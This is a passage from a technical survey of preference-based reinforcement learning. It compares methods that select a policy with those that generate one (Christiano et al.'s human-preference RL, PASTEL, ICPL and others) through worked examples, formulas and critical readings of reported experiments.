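The experiments used two simulated tasks, choosing monthly drug doses for a cancer patient and driving an underpowered car up a hill. Akrour and colleagues compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy in two rounds on the cancer task and seven on the hill. APRIL caught up after 15 rounds on both, with one answer per round and no demonstration. A general-purpose search that did not learn the preferences never caught up. APRIL needed few answers, but they came from a program that always applied the same rule, and the policies had only two quantities to observe and one to control.

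### A Bayesian method that learns the policy directly

In the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli published *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. They assumed the person has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer the trajectory closer to what that policy would do. The program starts with a probability distribution over possible target policies and updates it after every answer. It then uses the most probable target as its policy, so it doesn't have to search separately for a policy with high utility.

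Each query shows two short trajectories that begin in the same state, which makes them easy to compare but requires a simulator that can start from any state. The program generates trajectories whose comparison will reveal the most about the target. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the simulated answers in the experiments came from the same Bayesian model that the program used for learning. The experiments therefore tested whether the method works when its assumptions are true, but did not show whether those assumptions describe people.

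### Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences

Christiano and colleagues combined the short trajectories from this method with the learned utility from Akrour's group, and applied them to much larger tasks. Their policies and preference model were deep neural networks. The network for the Atari games received the screen's pixels, with no hand-made features.

A person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and answers that the left is better, the right is better, they are equal, or it is impossible to tell. The program discards the last kind of answer. The reward model $\hat r$ gives a number to each step, depending on what the agent observes and does, and the clip's utility is the sum of these numbers. The predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

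$$\hat P(1 \succ 2)=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)},$$

where $o_t$ is the observation and $a_t$ the action at step $t$. This is the Bradley–Terry model with clips as the options. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to reduce the *cross-entropy loss*,

$$-\sum\big[\mu_1\log \hat P(1\succ 2)+\mu_2\log \hat P(2\succ 1)\big],$$

over all the stored answers. If the person chose clip 1, then $\mu_1=1$ and $\mu_2=0$; if they called it a tie, both are one half. A model that gave the chosen clip a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 on that answer, and one that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. The person never scores a single step, but similar steps turn up in many clips, so the model can work out which of them make a clip better.

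Christiano and colleagues added two things to this basic scheme. They assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, however obvious the choice. The predicted probability then never exceeds 95 per cent, which limits how much one careless answer can distort the model. They also trained three reward networks on different random samples of the answers and averaged their outputs. The program chose which clips to show based on how much the three networks disagreed, although this made the results worse on some tasks.

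A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on the predicted rewards, as it would on any other reward. It uses a *policy gradient*, meaning that it repeatedly makes small changes to the policy network so that actions followed by high predicted reward become more likely. The agent keeps practising while people compare its clips and the reward model learns from their answers. For the robots, people made a quarter of the comparisons at the start, using clips from an untrained policy, and the rest during training at a gradually falling rate.

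| Task | Human answers | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | contractors, or an author on two tasks |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | contractors |
| Robot doing repeated backflips | 900 | the authors |
| Robot running on one leg | 800 | the authors |
| Driving level with other cars in a game | about 1,300 | the authors |

With 700 answers, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. With 1,400 answers from a simulated user, they did slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success. Human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, except on the task of making a four-legged robot run. There they were more useful, apparently because the contractors who gave the answers had been told to favour robots that stood upright.

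The results for Atari were more mixed. With 3,300 simulated answers, the program matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on *BeamRider* and *Pong*. It improved a great deal on *Breakout* and *Space Invaders* but never matched reinforcement learning there. With human answers, it failed to get past the first level of *Qbert*, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game *Enduro*, human answers led to a better result than the true reward did. The game rewards overtaking, which an untrained agent rarely manages by chance, whereas people also gave credit for getting closer to the car in front. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to luck.

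The backflip is the clearest demonstration of generating a policy. No policy in the starting set could do one, and nobody had written a reward for it, yet an agent learned to flip, land upright and repeat the move from less than an hour of human feedback. In general, people took three to five seconds per answer and judged less than 1 per cent of what the agents did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost $25.

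### What happens when all the questions come first

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the answers from a simulated user at the beginning of training, with poor results. In *Pong*, where players score by hitting a ball past each other, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

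The reward model had learned only part of the true reward. Clips from an untrained player probably show many missed balls and few skilful attacks, so the answers provide a lot of information about missing the ball but little about attacking well. As the policy improves, it reaches situations unlike any that the person has judged, and the model's predictions there are guesses. If the questions had continued, someone would have seen the endless rallies and could have preferred clips in which the agent scored.

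### Drone acrobatics in 2025

Later systems have kept this loop and improved its parts. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, used it to teach a small drone to fly repeated vertical loops. Their main change was to take account of how uncertain the reward model is. They trained five reward networks and calculated, for each clip, the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of the predicted total reward. The predicted chance of preferring clip 1 is then

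$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 2 and the combined standard deviation (the square root) is 1, the prediction is 98 per cent. If the combined standard deviation is 4, it falls to 69 per cent. Their method, REC, also gives the policy a bonus for visiting states where the networks disagree, and it regularly restarts the network that has done worst on new answers.

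With 1,000 simulated answers, REC earned 88 per cent as much reward as a policy trained directly on the hand-written reward. A standard preference-based method earned 55 per cent. However, these are averages of only three runs that varied widely, and one intermediate version of REC did worse than the standard method.

Merk and colleagues then replaced the simulated user with a person, who gave 1,000 usable answers in a session that took 4 hours and 43 minutes, including training. The resulting policy flew the loops on a real drone without further training. The same method learned a vertical figure of eight from human answers, without a hand-written reward. The person who compared the clips had also written the reward, but their choices matched it only 61 per cent of the time, excluding ties. The 88 per cent figure therefore shows how well REC recovers a known reward, but is much weaker evidence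 of whether people like the flying.

### Breeding policies without gradients

A policy gradient needs a policy that can change by small amounts. A decision tree's thresholds can change this way, but its depth must be a whole number. A reward model that scores single steps also would not account for the tree's depth. Evolutionary search can handle both problems. It keeps a population of policies and gives each one a *fitness*, a number or rank that determines which policies become parents. It then creates the next generation from the parents by mutation and crossover.

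*Mutation* makes a random change to one parent, such as moving a threshold, replacing an action or deleting a branch. *Crossover* combines parts of two parents. If one tree drives well on the first half of the pothole road and another on the second half, their child can check whether the position is below 25, then use the first tree's branch if it is and the second's if it isn't. Crossover works well when the parts are useful separately, but may fail badly when they depend on each other.

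Mutation can find the tree that random sampling almost never finds. Suppose again that a tree needs ten correct thresholds and that a random threshold has a one in ten chance of being right. Sampling whole trees takes ten billion attempts on average. Now start with all ten wrong, redraw one threshold at a time, and keep a change only if the fitness rises. With $k$ thresholds still wrong, the chance of fixing one is $(k/10)\times(1/10)$, so the average number of attempts is

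$$\sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac{100}{k}\approx 293.$$

The calculation assumes that every correct threshold raises the fitness by itself, as it would if each one avoided a pothole. If the tree were useful only when all ten thresholds were correct, the search would have nothing to guide it. Akrour and colleagues prove a similar result for PPL on an artificial problem in which every step to the right is an improvement.

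The 293 attempts use no queries if the preference model supplies the fitness, as in Milani and colleagues' PASTEL, but if the person supplies it directly, they must answer new queries in every generation.

### Repeated selection that becomes generation

Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built an evolutionary method that uses no preference model. In each generation, the program draws the parameters of seven policies from a probability distribution. It selects the best three by comparing the policies' trajectories, then shifts the distribution towards those three for the next generation.

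The program selects policies through a *race*, in which it runs every policy several times and counts how often each policy's trajectories beat those of each rival. It uses Hoeffding's inequality to put a margin of error around each win rate, and a comparison is settled once that margin excludes one half. The program stops running a policy when its place inside or outside the top three is certain enough and no unsettled comparison requires more runs of it. It ranks policies by how many others they beat, so it can still choose when preferences form a cycle.

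Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that, given enough runs, the race picks the right policies with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. The number of runs per policy grows like

$$\frac{1}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{K^2 n_{\max}}{\delta},$$

where $K$ is the number of policies, $n_{\max}$ is the most runs allowed for each, and $\Delta$ is the distance between one half and the policy's win rate against its closest rival. The proof covers one race and not the whole search.

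A single race is a selection method, much like the elimination procedures for dueling bandits. If the program stopped after the first race and recommended the winner, it would be selecting a policy. Instead, it draws new policies near the winners, so the answers determine which policies it creates, which makes the whole method generative.

Mistakes also matter less in an evolutionary search. If the best policy is wrongly eliminated, a similar one may appear in the next generation, whereas with a fixed set it is lost for good. Busa-Fekete and colleagues suggest that very high confidence in each race is probably unnecessary, and they used $\delta=0.2$, a 20 per cent chance of error, in their experiments.

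The method was tested on a version of the cancer task that put the patient's survival first. If the patient survived under both treatments, one treatment counted as better only if it was no worse on either toxicity or final tumour size; otherwise the two were incomparable. This rule removes the need to decide how many points to deduct for a death, which the standard numerical reward for this task sets at 60.

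In a variant with a lower risk of death, Busa-Fekete and colleagues' method and another preference-based method kept more simulated patients alive than methods trained on the numerical reward. But the two preference-based methods scored no better on that reward than constant or random doses. The researchers take this as a sign that the reward did not represent the real goal.

A person could not have answered all the comparisons. Running two policies 20 times each gives 400 pairs of trajectories, and seven policies form 21 pairs, so one generation could involve 8,400 comparisons. The training budget was 10,000 simulated treatments. The program discards the answers after using them to shift its distribution, so it can't apply what it learned about one generation to the next, as a preference model would. Busa-Fekete and colleagues mention, as future work, training a model to replace some comparisons.

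### Writing new rewards for a racing game

A more recent system alternates between selecting policies and generating new reward functions to train the next ones. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a one-sentence goal, to win races while following the rules and being a good sport. In each round, the language model wrote ten reward functions, and the system used five of them to train one agent each. A vision-language model, which can process images as well as text, then compared all ten pairs of agents using video and driving data. A Bradley–Terry model turned these answers into a ranking. A person watched only the top agent and wrote a comment, which the language model used to write the next ten reward functions.

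After four rounds, Ma and colleagues trained a final agent and compared it with GT Sophy, an agent that can beat top human players and whose reward experts had refined over a long time. They repeated the whole process ten times for each version of the system:

| Version | Runs within the limits on contact and leaving the track | Runs that beat GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
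| One reward per round, so no ranking | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Language model comments in place of the person | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Ten runs are too few to be confident about the difference between three wins and one. The human comments had a clearer effect on rule-keeping, with ten acceptable agents compared with three.

The ranking model agreed with human judges 74 per cent of the time, and the judges agreed with each other 79 per cent of the time. With video alone, the model's agreement fell to 63 per cent. It seems to have relied heavily on the driving data, which the judges did not have.

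The system saves human effort by using a lot of computing. Training GT Sophy takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStations. The trial agents each received a fifth as much training, or roughly two days, and every run of the full system needed 20 of them. By comparison, a person needs little time to comment on the best of five agents.

### How far a generated policy can fall short

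For a utility that is a weighted sum of features, a short calculation shows where the loss from generating comes from. (It is elementary and does not come from any of the papers above.) Let $\theta$ be the person's true weights and $\hat\theta$ the learned ones. Let $f^*$ be the features of the best achievable policy and $\hat f$ the features of the policy that the search returns. The shortfall in utility is

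$$\theta\cdot f^*-\theta\cdot\hat f=\hat\theta\cdot(f^*-\hat f)+(\theta-\hat\theta)\cdot(f^*-\hat f).$$

The first term on the right is how much higher the learned model rates the best policy than the one found. It can't be larger than the gap between the highest rating that any achievable policy could get and the rating of the policy found. Call this gap the *optimiser error*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. Therefore

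$$\text{shortfall}\ \le\ \text{optimiser error}+\|\theta-\hat\theta\|\cdot\|f^*-\hat f\|.$$

(Because the answers do not fix the scale of utility, $\hat\theta$ should first be rescaled to match $\theta$ as closely as possible.)

The optimiser error comes from an imperfect search, so it would remain even if the person's weights were known exactly. In *Enduro*, for example, reinforcement learning struggled to discover overtaking even with the true reward. More computing or a better search method can reduce this error. More answers can reduce it only if they make the reward easier to learn from, as they did in that game.

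The product bounds the utility lost by searching with the wrong weights. Suppose the learned penalty is 0.1 for the person who subtracts 0.5 per level of depth. Three trees are achievable, with reward 45 at depth 0, reward 48 at depth 4, and reward 49 at depth 10. The model rates them at 45, 47.6 and 48, so the search returns the ten-level tree. Its true utility is 44, while the four-level tree's is 46. The optimiser error is zero because the search found the tree the model rates highest. The weights are off by 0.4, and the features of the two trees differ by $\sqrt{1^2+6^2}\approx 6.1$, so the bound is about 2.4. The actual shortfall is 2.

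The same bound applies to selecting, with the best policy in the set replacing the best achievable one. A program can usually rate every member of a fixed set, so the optimiser error is zero, and the distance between features cannot exceed the spread of the set. If all the trees in the set had depths within one level of each other, the loss from the wrong penalty could be at most 0.4. A generating method has no such limit, so an error in the weights that does little harm among similar policies does much more when the search can reach policies with very different features.

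The weights are also least reliable in the directions that the queries have not explored. An answer gives information about $\theta$ only along the difference between the two feature vectors shown. If every tree in the queries changes lanes about equally often, the answers give almost no information about lane changes, and the model may leave their weight at zero. Suppose the person actually loses 0.2 units of utility with each lane change. A search that finds a policy earning half a unit more reward with 20 extra lane changes will then return a policy that is 3.5 units worse. Searches tend to find such policies because they look for the highest rating, and some of the highest ratings are mistakes. In language models, this problem is called over-optimisation.

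The linear bound does not apply directly to a neural reward model, but the endless rallies in *Pong* follow the same pattern. Interleaving helps because it turns the result of a bad search into an informative query. If the program shows the ten-level tree beside "always take lane one", the person in the example should prefer "always take lane one", which implies a penalty above 0.4 per level. With any estimate between 0.4 and 0.75, the next search returns the four-level tree.

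## Experiments that set selecting against generating

Two recent studies compare selecting and generating fairly directly. Milani and colleagues tested PASTEL, their method for breeding decision trees, against versions with parts removed, including one that never breeds new trees. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ICPL*, had a language model write reward functions for simulated robots, either all in advance or in rounds guided by which behaviour a person liked.

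### How PASTEL combines questions and breeding

To build PASTEL's starting set of trees, Milani and colleagues first train a neural network to maximize reward, then use an existing method called VIPER to train trees that imitate it. VIPER runs a tree, records what the network would have done in each state the tree reached, adds these corrections to the training data, and trains a new tree. VIPER normally keeps only the best tree. PASTEL keeps all of them and repeats the process under several depth limits to make the set more varied.

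PASTEL also starts with three different guesses at the person's weights $\theta$. It then repeats these steps until the query budget runs out:

1. Discard every tree that is *dominated*, meaning that another tree is at least as good on all features and better on at least one.
2. Choose two of the remaining trees and ask the person which they prefer.
3. Update the three estimates of $\theta$.
4. Run three evolutionary searches, each using one of the estimates to rate the trees.
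5. Combine the results into the candidate set for the next query.

Step 1 removes comparisons with an obvious answer. It also relies on everybody agreeing which direction is better for each feature. Someone who wanted a deep tree, perhaps because it checks more conditions, would rarely see one unless it also earned more reward.

For step 2, PASTEL calculates how each estimate would change if the person chose the first tree and if they chose the second. It picks the pair whose two resulting weight vectors differ most in direction, averaged over the three estimates. The two vectors always differ by a fixed multiple of the difference in features, so this rule favours trees with very different features but similar ratings under the current estimates.

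The update in step 3 is a small step of logistic regression:

$$\hat\theta \leftarrow \hat\theta+\alpha\,\big(o-\sigma(\hat\theta\cdot\Delta f)\big)\,\Delta f.$$

Here $\Delta f$ is the first tree's features minus the second's, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $o$ is 1 if the person chose the first tree and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are two features, reward and shallowness, both scaled from 0 to 1 and both currently weighted 0.5. The first tree is 0.1 worse on reward and 0.6 better on shallowness, so the model gives it a 56 per cent chance of being chosen. If the person chooses it, a step size of 0.5 moves the weights to about 0.48 and 0.63. If the model had predicted that choice with 95 per cent confidence, the weights would hardly have moved.

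The search in step 4 swaps branches between trees and mutates them. One kind of mutation deletes a branch and rebuilds it by imitating the neural network on the states that reach that point, so the new branch is likely to produce sensible driving. After the last query, the method recommends a tree by a vote of the three estimates. A 20-query run takes about five minutes, compared with about one minute for a simple selecting method.

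### The tasks and the simulated users

Milani and colleagues tested PASTEL on PotholeWorld with 40 queries and on CartPole with 20. CartPole is a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, for a reward of up to 500. In both tests, the features were reward, depth, number of leaves, and a yes-or-no feature. On CartPole, the yes-or-no feature was whether the tree uses a particular one of the four available measurements, such as the angle of the pole.

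Each of the 35 simulated users weights four features in multiples of 0.25, and the absolute values of the weights sum to 1. There are exactly 35 ways to divide 1 among four features in such steps, so the users apparently all agree on which direction is better for each feature and differ only in how much they care about each one. In 15 of the 35 divisions, reward has no weight.

This makes one of the two baselines easy to beat. For that baseline, Milani and colleagues used VIPER on its own, which ignores preferences and recommends the tree with the highest reward. Many of the users don't care about that reward, so it would be surprising if PASTEL lost to VIPER.

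The second baseline, Randomized Dueling Preference Selection (RDPS), applies the champion rule from the section on selecting to the initial trees. PASTEL ended with better-aligned trees than both baselines on both tasks. On PotholeWorld, however, RDPS guessed well from the start and then hardly improved with more queries, which is how the champion rule tends to behave when answers are noisy.

Unlike PASTEL, RDPS doesn't learn the weights, choose informative pairs, remove dominated trees or generate new ones. PASTEL's better results therefore can't show how much generating new trees contributed.

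### How the scores work

Milani and colleagues rescaled utility so that 1 is the utility of the best tree that PASTEL's evolutionary search finds when it knows the user's true weights. They set the bottom of the scale by running the same search with the weights reversed. A score of 0.98 therefore means that PASTEL lost little by having to learn the weights from answers. The tree could still be far from the best possible one, because the scale doesn't account for trees that the search can't find. The rescaling doesn't change which of two trees scores higher for a given user.

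Milani and colleagues label the noise settings $\beta=10$ easy, $\beta=30$ medium and $\beta=50$ hard, but in their formula a higher $\beta$ makes the answers *less* noisy. If one tree's utility is 0.1 higher than another's, the user picks it 73 per cent of the time at $\beta=10$ and 99 per cent at $\beta=50$. Either the labels are reversed or the experiments used a different formula. PASTEL beat both baselines at all three settings on CartPole, so that result holds in either case. But the main experiments used $\beta=10$, and it's unclear whether that was the most or least noisy setting.

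### Removing one part of PASTEL at a time

The cleaner evidence comes from an *ablation study*, in which researchers remove one part of a system and measure what changes. The table shows average scores and their standard errors.

| Version of PASTEL | PotholeWorld | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.977 ± 0.004 | 0.987 ± 0.003 |
| Selects from the initial trees, with learned weights | 0.935 ± 0.004 | 0.887 ± 0.020 |
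| Asks all its questions first, then generates | 0.716 ± 0.047 | 0.986 ± 0.003 |
| Keeps dominated trees | 0.967 ± 0.005 | 0.964 ± 0.008 |
| Asks about random pairs | 0.971 ± 0.005 | 0.988 ± 0.003 |

The selecting version has the same budget as the full method, and it learns the weights and chooses pairs in the same way. Generating policies instead of selecting them raised the score by 0.042 on PotholeWorld and by 0.100 on CartPole. This closed about two thirds of the gap to a perfect score of 1 on PotholeWorld and nearly nine tenths of it on CartPole.

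Filtering and the method of choosing pairs mattered much less. Choosing pairs at random made almost no difference, although the trees in them were still undominated and the candidate set still improved between queries.

Surprisingly, asking all the questions first and then generating policies (third row) did much worse on PotholeWorld than not generating at all, though it was as good as the full method on CartPole. Milani and colleagues conclude that generating new policies has the largest effect on performance overall. This is true of CartPole, but on PotholeWorld the timing of the generation had the largest effect.

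The late-generating version also had a much larger standard error. If Milani and colleagues calculated it across the 35 users, the users' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.28. Since the average was 0.716 and the maximum about 1, some users must then have scored below 0.5. The method probably worked well for many users and badly for a minority, which would be worse in practice than the average suggests.

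### Why generating late did worse than selecting

Milani and colleagues attribute this to the initial trees' poor coverage of the good regions on PotholeWorld. Without interleaving, the user spends all 40 answers comparing mediocre trees, and the later search uses a worse estimate of the weights. On CartPole, the initial trees were already varied enough for the system to learn what the user wanted from the answers.

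How VIPER works may explain the poor coverage, though this is an inference. An expert that weaves between the potholes rarely needs lane one, the safe lane. A small tree that imitates the expert may then stay in lane two or three and hit many potholes. In the version of the road in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, lane three has 15 potholes, so a car that never leaves it earns about −25, while a car that stays in lane one earns 45. Weaving past every pothole without using lane one divides the drive into 18 stretches, which requires a tree with at least 18 leaves. A tree with two questions and three leaves could still improve on the safe policy by about 1.2, by using a stretch of about 13 units between two potholes in lane three and taking lane one elsewhere. Imitating an expert that weaves is unlikely to produce such a tree.

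But poor coverage can't be the whole explanation. The selecting version scored 0.935 with the same initial trees, so the set must have contained a fairly good tree for most users. Both versions also asked their 40 questions about that set, so their estimates of the weights should have been about equally accurate. Those estimates were accurate enough to pick a good tree from the set but not to guide a search outside it.

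A likely reason, again an inference, is that the search left the region that the answers covered, as described in the previous section. Suppose a person loses 0.5 units of utility per leaf and doesn't care about depth, and every initial tree is a chain, in which each question either ends in an action or leads to the next question. A chain always has one more leaf than levels, so comparing chains can't show whether the person dislikes leaves or levels. A learner that puts the whole penalty on depth will still rank every initial tree correctly.

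When the system starts searching, it finds two trees with four levels. One is a chain with five leaves that earns 47, and the other is a fully branched tree with 16 leaves that earns 49. The learner rates the chain at 45 and the branched tree at 47, so it recommends the branched tree. The person's true utilities are 44.5 for the chain and 41 for the branched tree, so they lose 3.5 units because of a mistake that did no harm while the system was only selecting. The product term in the error bound from the previous section accounts for this loss. If the person had seen the two trees side by side, they would have chosen the chain, and that choice would have shown that leaves matter.

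The search might instead have lost good trees, since each generation replaces the one before, but this probably isn't the main cause because the full method uses the same search and scored 0.977. The full method also searches more, running after each of the 40 answers, while the late-generating version searches only at the end. Some of the benefit of interleaving may come from this extra searching. A fairer test would give the late-generating version the same amount of computation, but nobody has reported one on PotholeWorld. Extra searching with the wrong weights might not help much.

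These experiments used only simulated users, whose preferences had exactly the linear form that PASTEL assumes. A mismatch with real preferences would affect every version that learns weights, but it would probably harm generating a policy more than selecting one, because a search can exploit whatever the model leaves out.

### Revising reward functions with a language model

Yu and colleagues' method, In-Context Preference Learning (ICPL), generates policies indirectly. A language model receives a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes six reward functions as short programs. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains one policy on each. A person watches a video of each policy and picks the best and the worst. The language model then receives the reward functions for those two, along with records of how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes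 six new functions. After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners.

Picking the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and picking the worst of the other five takes four. Five rounds therefore take 45 comparisons, and the final choice takes four more, which gives a budget of 49 queries.

The program puts the person's choices directly in the language model's *context*, its input text, instead of using them to fit a numerical model of the person's utility. In one simulation, the task was to make a humanoid robot run as fast as possible. The first winning reward function gave half its weight to speed and the rest to smooth movement and to staying close to a target speed. Over the next three rounds the weight on speed rose to 0.8, and in the fifth round the language model added a term for staying upright. The score of each round's best policy rose from 5.8 to 8.2.

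For comparison, Yu and colleagues used a version called OpenLoop, in which the language model writes all 30 reward functions without feedback and the experimenters keep the best result. OpenLoop is a selecting method because all the policies can be trained before anyone answers a question. It has no identification error in the simulated experiments, because the program picks the policy with the highest true score. Both methods train 30 policies per run, so the amount of training is the same.

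### Comparing ICPL with 30 functions written in advance

OpenLoop isn't quite free of queries. Somebody has to find the best of 30 policies, which takes 29 comparisons if the answers are noiseless. ICPL uses 49. One of Yu and colleagues' ablations happens to close this gap. It leaves out the worst video and most of the training history, so the person only has to pick the best of six in each round. That takes 25 comparisons over five rounds plus four at the end, which is also 29. (Yu and colleagues do not draw this comparison themselves.)

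| Task | What the score measures | OpenLoop, 29 comparisons | ICPL with best choices only, 29 | Full ICPL, 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | distance from the target, as a negative number | −0.041 | −0.014 | −0.020 |
| Anymal (robot dog) | error in following commands, as a negative number | −0.016 | −0.014 | −0.007 |
| Ant | running speed | 9.35 | 11.97 | 12.04 |
| Humanoid | running speed | 8.31 | 8.21 | 9.23 |
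| Franka (robot arm) | share of attempts that open a cabinet | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| ShadowHand | successful turns of an object in a row | 9.48 | 13.66 | 13.23 |
| AllegroHand | successful turns of an object in a row | 23.88 | 25.39 | 25.03 |

On two easier tasks, balancing a pole and balancing a ball, every method reached the maximum score. On Franka, at least one of the 30 functions written in advance already opened the cabinet nearly every time, so there was nothing left for feedback to improve. Full ICPL did better on the other six tasks, with the clearest gains on Ant and ShadowHand. With equal numbers of comparisons, generating still did better on five of the seven tasks in the table, but it was slightly worse on Humanoid and failed badly on Franka.

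The results are hard to interpret because each number in the table is the best score from five runs. Each run's score is itself the best from five rounds of six policies, so each number is the best of 150 policies. The runs varied a lot, with standard deviations on Ant of 2.3 for OpenLoop and 1.7 for ICPL. If scores are normally distributed, the difference between two best-of-five scores on Ant would have a standard deviation of about 1.9 by chance alone. The actual difference was 2.7. On ShadowHand, the standard deviation would be about 2.1, and the actual difference was 3.8. Neither result is convincing by itself. But ICPL scored strictly higher on all six tasks, which would happen by chance only about once in 64 experiments if the two methods were equally good.

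Another ablation suggests that feedback besides the choices was also useful. When Yu and colleagues removed only the record of how earlier winning reward functions had behaved during training, the score fell from 12.04 to 10.50 on Ant and from 13.23 to 10.77 on ShadowHand. That record helps the language model identify, for example, a term that never changes or is so large that it dominates the others. This is more useful for debugging a reward function than for learning what the person wants. However, the version that removed both this record and the worst examples scored about as well as full ICPL on both tasks, so the ablations are inconsistent. With five runs per version, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

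### When thousands more queries did not help

Yu and colleagues also compared ICPL with three methods that learn a neural reward model from scratch, called PrefPPO, PEBBLE and SURF. They gave each method 49, 150, 1,500 or 15,000 simulated answers. More answers usually helped, but not always:

| Method and task | 49 queries | 150 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURF, Quadcopter | −1.20 | −1.11 | −0.31 | −0.27 |
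| PEBBLE, Ant | 5.99 | 7.26 | 9.36 | 8.54 |
| SURF, Humanoid | 2.41 | 4.31 | 3.58 | 3.53 |
| PrefPPO, Franka | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.325 | 0.040 |
| PEBBLE, ShadowHand | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

ICPL with 49 queries beat all of these scores, and Yu and colleagues conclude that it reduces human effort at least thirtyfold. But the three baselines also generate policies, so this comparison doesn't test generating against selecting. It mostly measures a language model's existing knowledge of robots and reward functions. Even OpenLoop, which selects the best of 30 guesses based on that knowledge, did better on all seven harder tasks than any of the three baselines. They generated policies from the answers to 15,000 queries, without that knowledge.

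The comparison wasn't entirely even. Each baseline run trains one policy, so a baseline's published score is the best of five policies, while ICPL's and OpenLoop's are the best of 150. Yu and colleagues also had to change two of the baselines. According to their preprint, they had the simulated user compare whole trajectories for PrefPPO, which normally uses short segments of equal length, and left out the part of SURF that creates extra training data by altering existing clips. These changes may have weakened the baselines, but they are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on ShadowHand, where OpenLoop scored 9.5 and no baseline exceeded 0.33.

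ICPL needs fewer human answers but doesn't reduce computing time. On the humanoid task, an ICPL run took about 16 hours, the same as PEBBLE with 1,500 queries, while PrefPPO with 1,500 queries took about two hours.

### Trials with people

Seven volunteers tested ICPL, five on the existing robot tasks and two on a new one. With real people in place of the simulated user, ICPL outperformed OpenLoop by 55 per cent on Quadcopter, 19 per cent on Ant, 13 per cent on ShadowHand, and only about 1 per cent on Humanoid and AllegroHand. Yu and colleagues report an average gain of 18.4 per cent, although the five figures they list average 18.0.

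The average gain depends heavily on Quadcopter and is about 9 per cent without it. The 55 per cent gain on that task means the drone hovered 0.018 units from its target instead of 0.041, but the standard deviation between runs was about 0.3 for both methods.

The comparison also involves two different language models. The OpenLoop scores are those Yu and colleagues reported for the simulated experiments, which used GPT-4-0613, a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The human trials used the newer GPT-4o, so some of the gain may come from a better language model writing the reward functions. Both models are old by now, and a stronger one might help either method. It could make better use of feedback, or write such good functions at the first attempt that feedback has little left to improve, as on Franka.

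One volunteer's choices on the humanoid task show how generating new policies can make up for a mistaken choice. In the first round, the volunteer picked a policy with a score of 4.5 over one with a score of 5.9, because the robots ran in different directions and their speeds were hard to compare on video. The language model then built on the slower policy's reward function, but the volunteer's later choices scored 6.1, 6.8, 6.4 and 7.0.

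The new task, which had no reward function, was to make a humanoid jump like a real human. The most common result was a robot that raised one leg, pushed off with the other and briefly left the ground. In the first round, a volunteer chose over this one a robot that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never took off. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before jumping.

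That first choice was good because the volunteer was picking a starting point for the next round. In a selecting method it would have been strange, since a robot that cannot leave the ground is a poor final recommendation for a jumping task. Someone who answers queries for a generating method may therefore do better to favour promising behaviour over the best current behaviour. However, a program that treats every answer as a statement of utility would interpret such a choice incorrectly.

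Twenty other volunteers then compared the jump from ICPL with the best jump from OpenLoop, and 17 preferred ICPL's. This is strong evidence that people prefer ICPL's video, but weaker evidence about the methods, because all 20 people judged the same two results.

### What the two studies leave unresolved

In both studies, generating policies usually improved on a premade set, by an amount that depended on how good the set was. The evidence for interleaving is narrower, coming from PotholeWorld, where a search after the last answer went wrong, and from the earlier *Pong* experiment by Christiano and colleagues. The timing made no difference on CartPole. Yu and colleagues didn't test a version of ICPL in which people judge only the first 30 reward functions and the language model then writes new ones without further answers.

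After each round, ICPL also tells the language model both which video the person liked and how the chosen reward functions behaved in training. An experiment could separate the effects of these two kinds of feedback by labeling a random video as the best and another as the worst, while still supplying the training records. If the robots improved almost as much as with the person's real answers, those answers would have contributed little. Comparing ICPL with OpenLoop can't separate the effects, because OpenLoop supplies neither kind of feedback.

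Both studies may also underestimate selecting, because they pair it with a set of policies built without regard to what people might want. PASTEL's selecting version had to choose among trees that imitate a reward-maximising expert. A selecting method could instead run the evolutionary search in advance for each of the 35 weight vectors, producing a good tree for every simulated user, and then use its 40 queries to find the tree that suits the person. This would leave almost no coverage gap on Milani and colleagues' scale, so the method might match PASTEL on both tasks.

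Preparing the set this way is practical only when there are few features, because each weight vector needs its own search. With ten features, there are 715 weight vectors if the weights vary in steps of a quarter, and 92,378 if they vary in steps of a tenth. A method that generates policies during querying only has to search with the weights that the person's answers have made plausible.

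## When a good first guess gives way to further feedback

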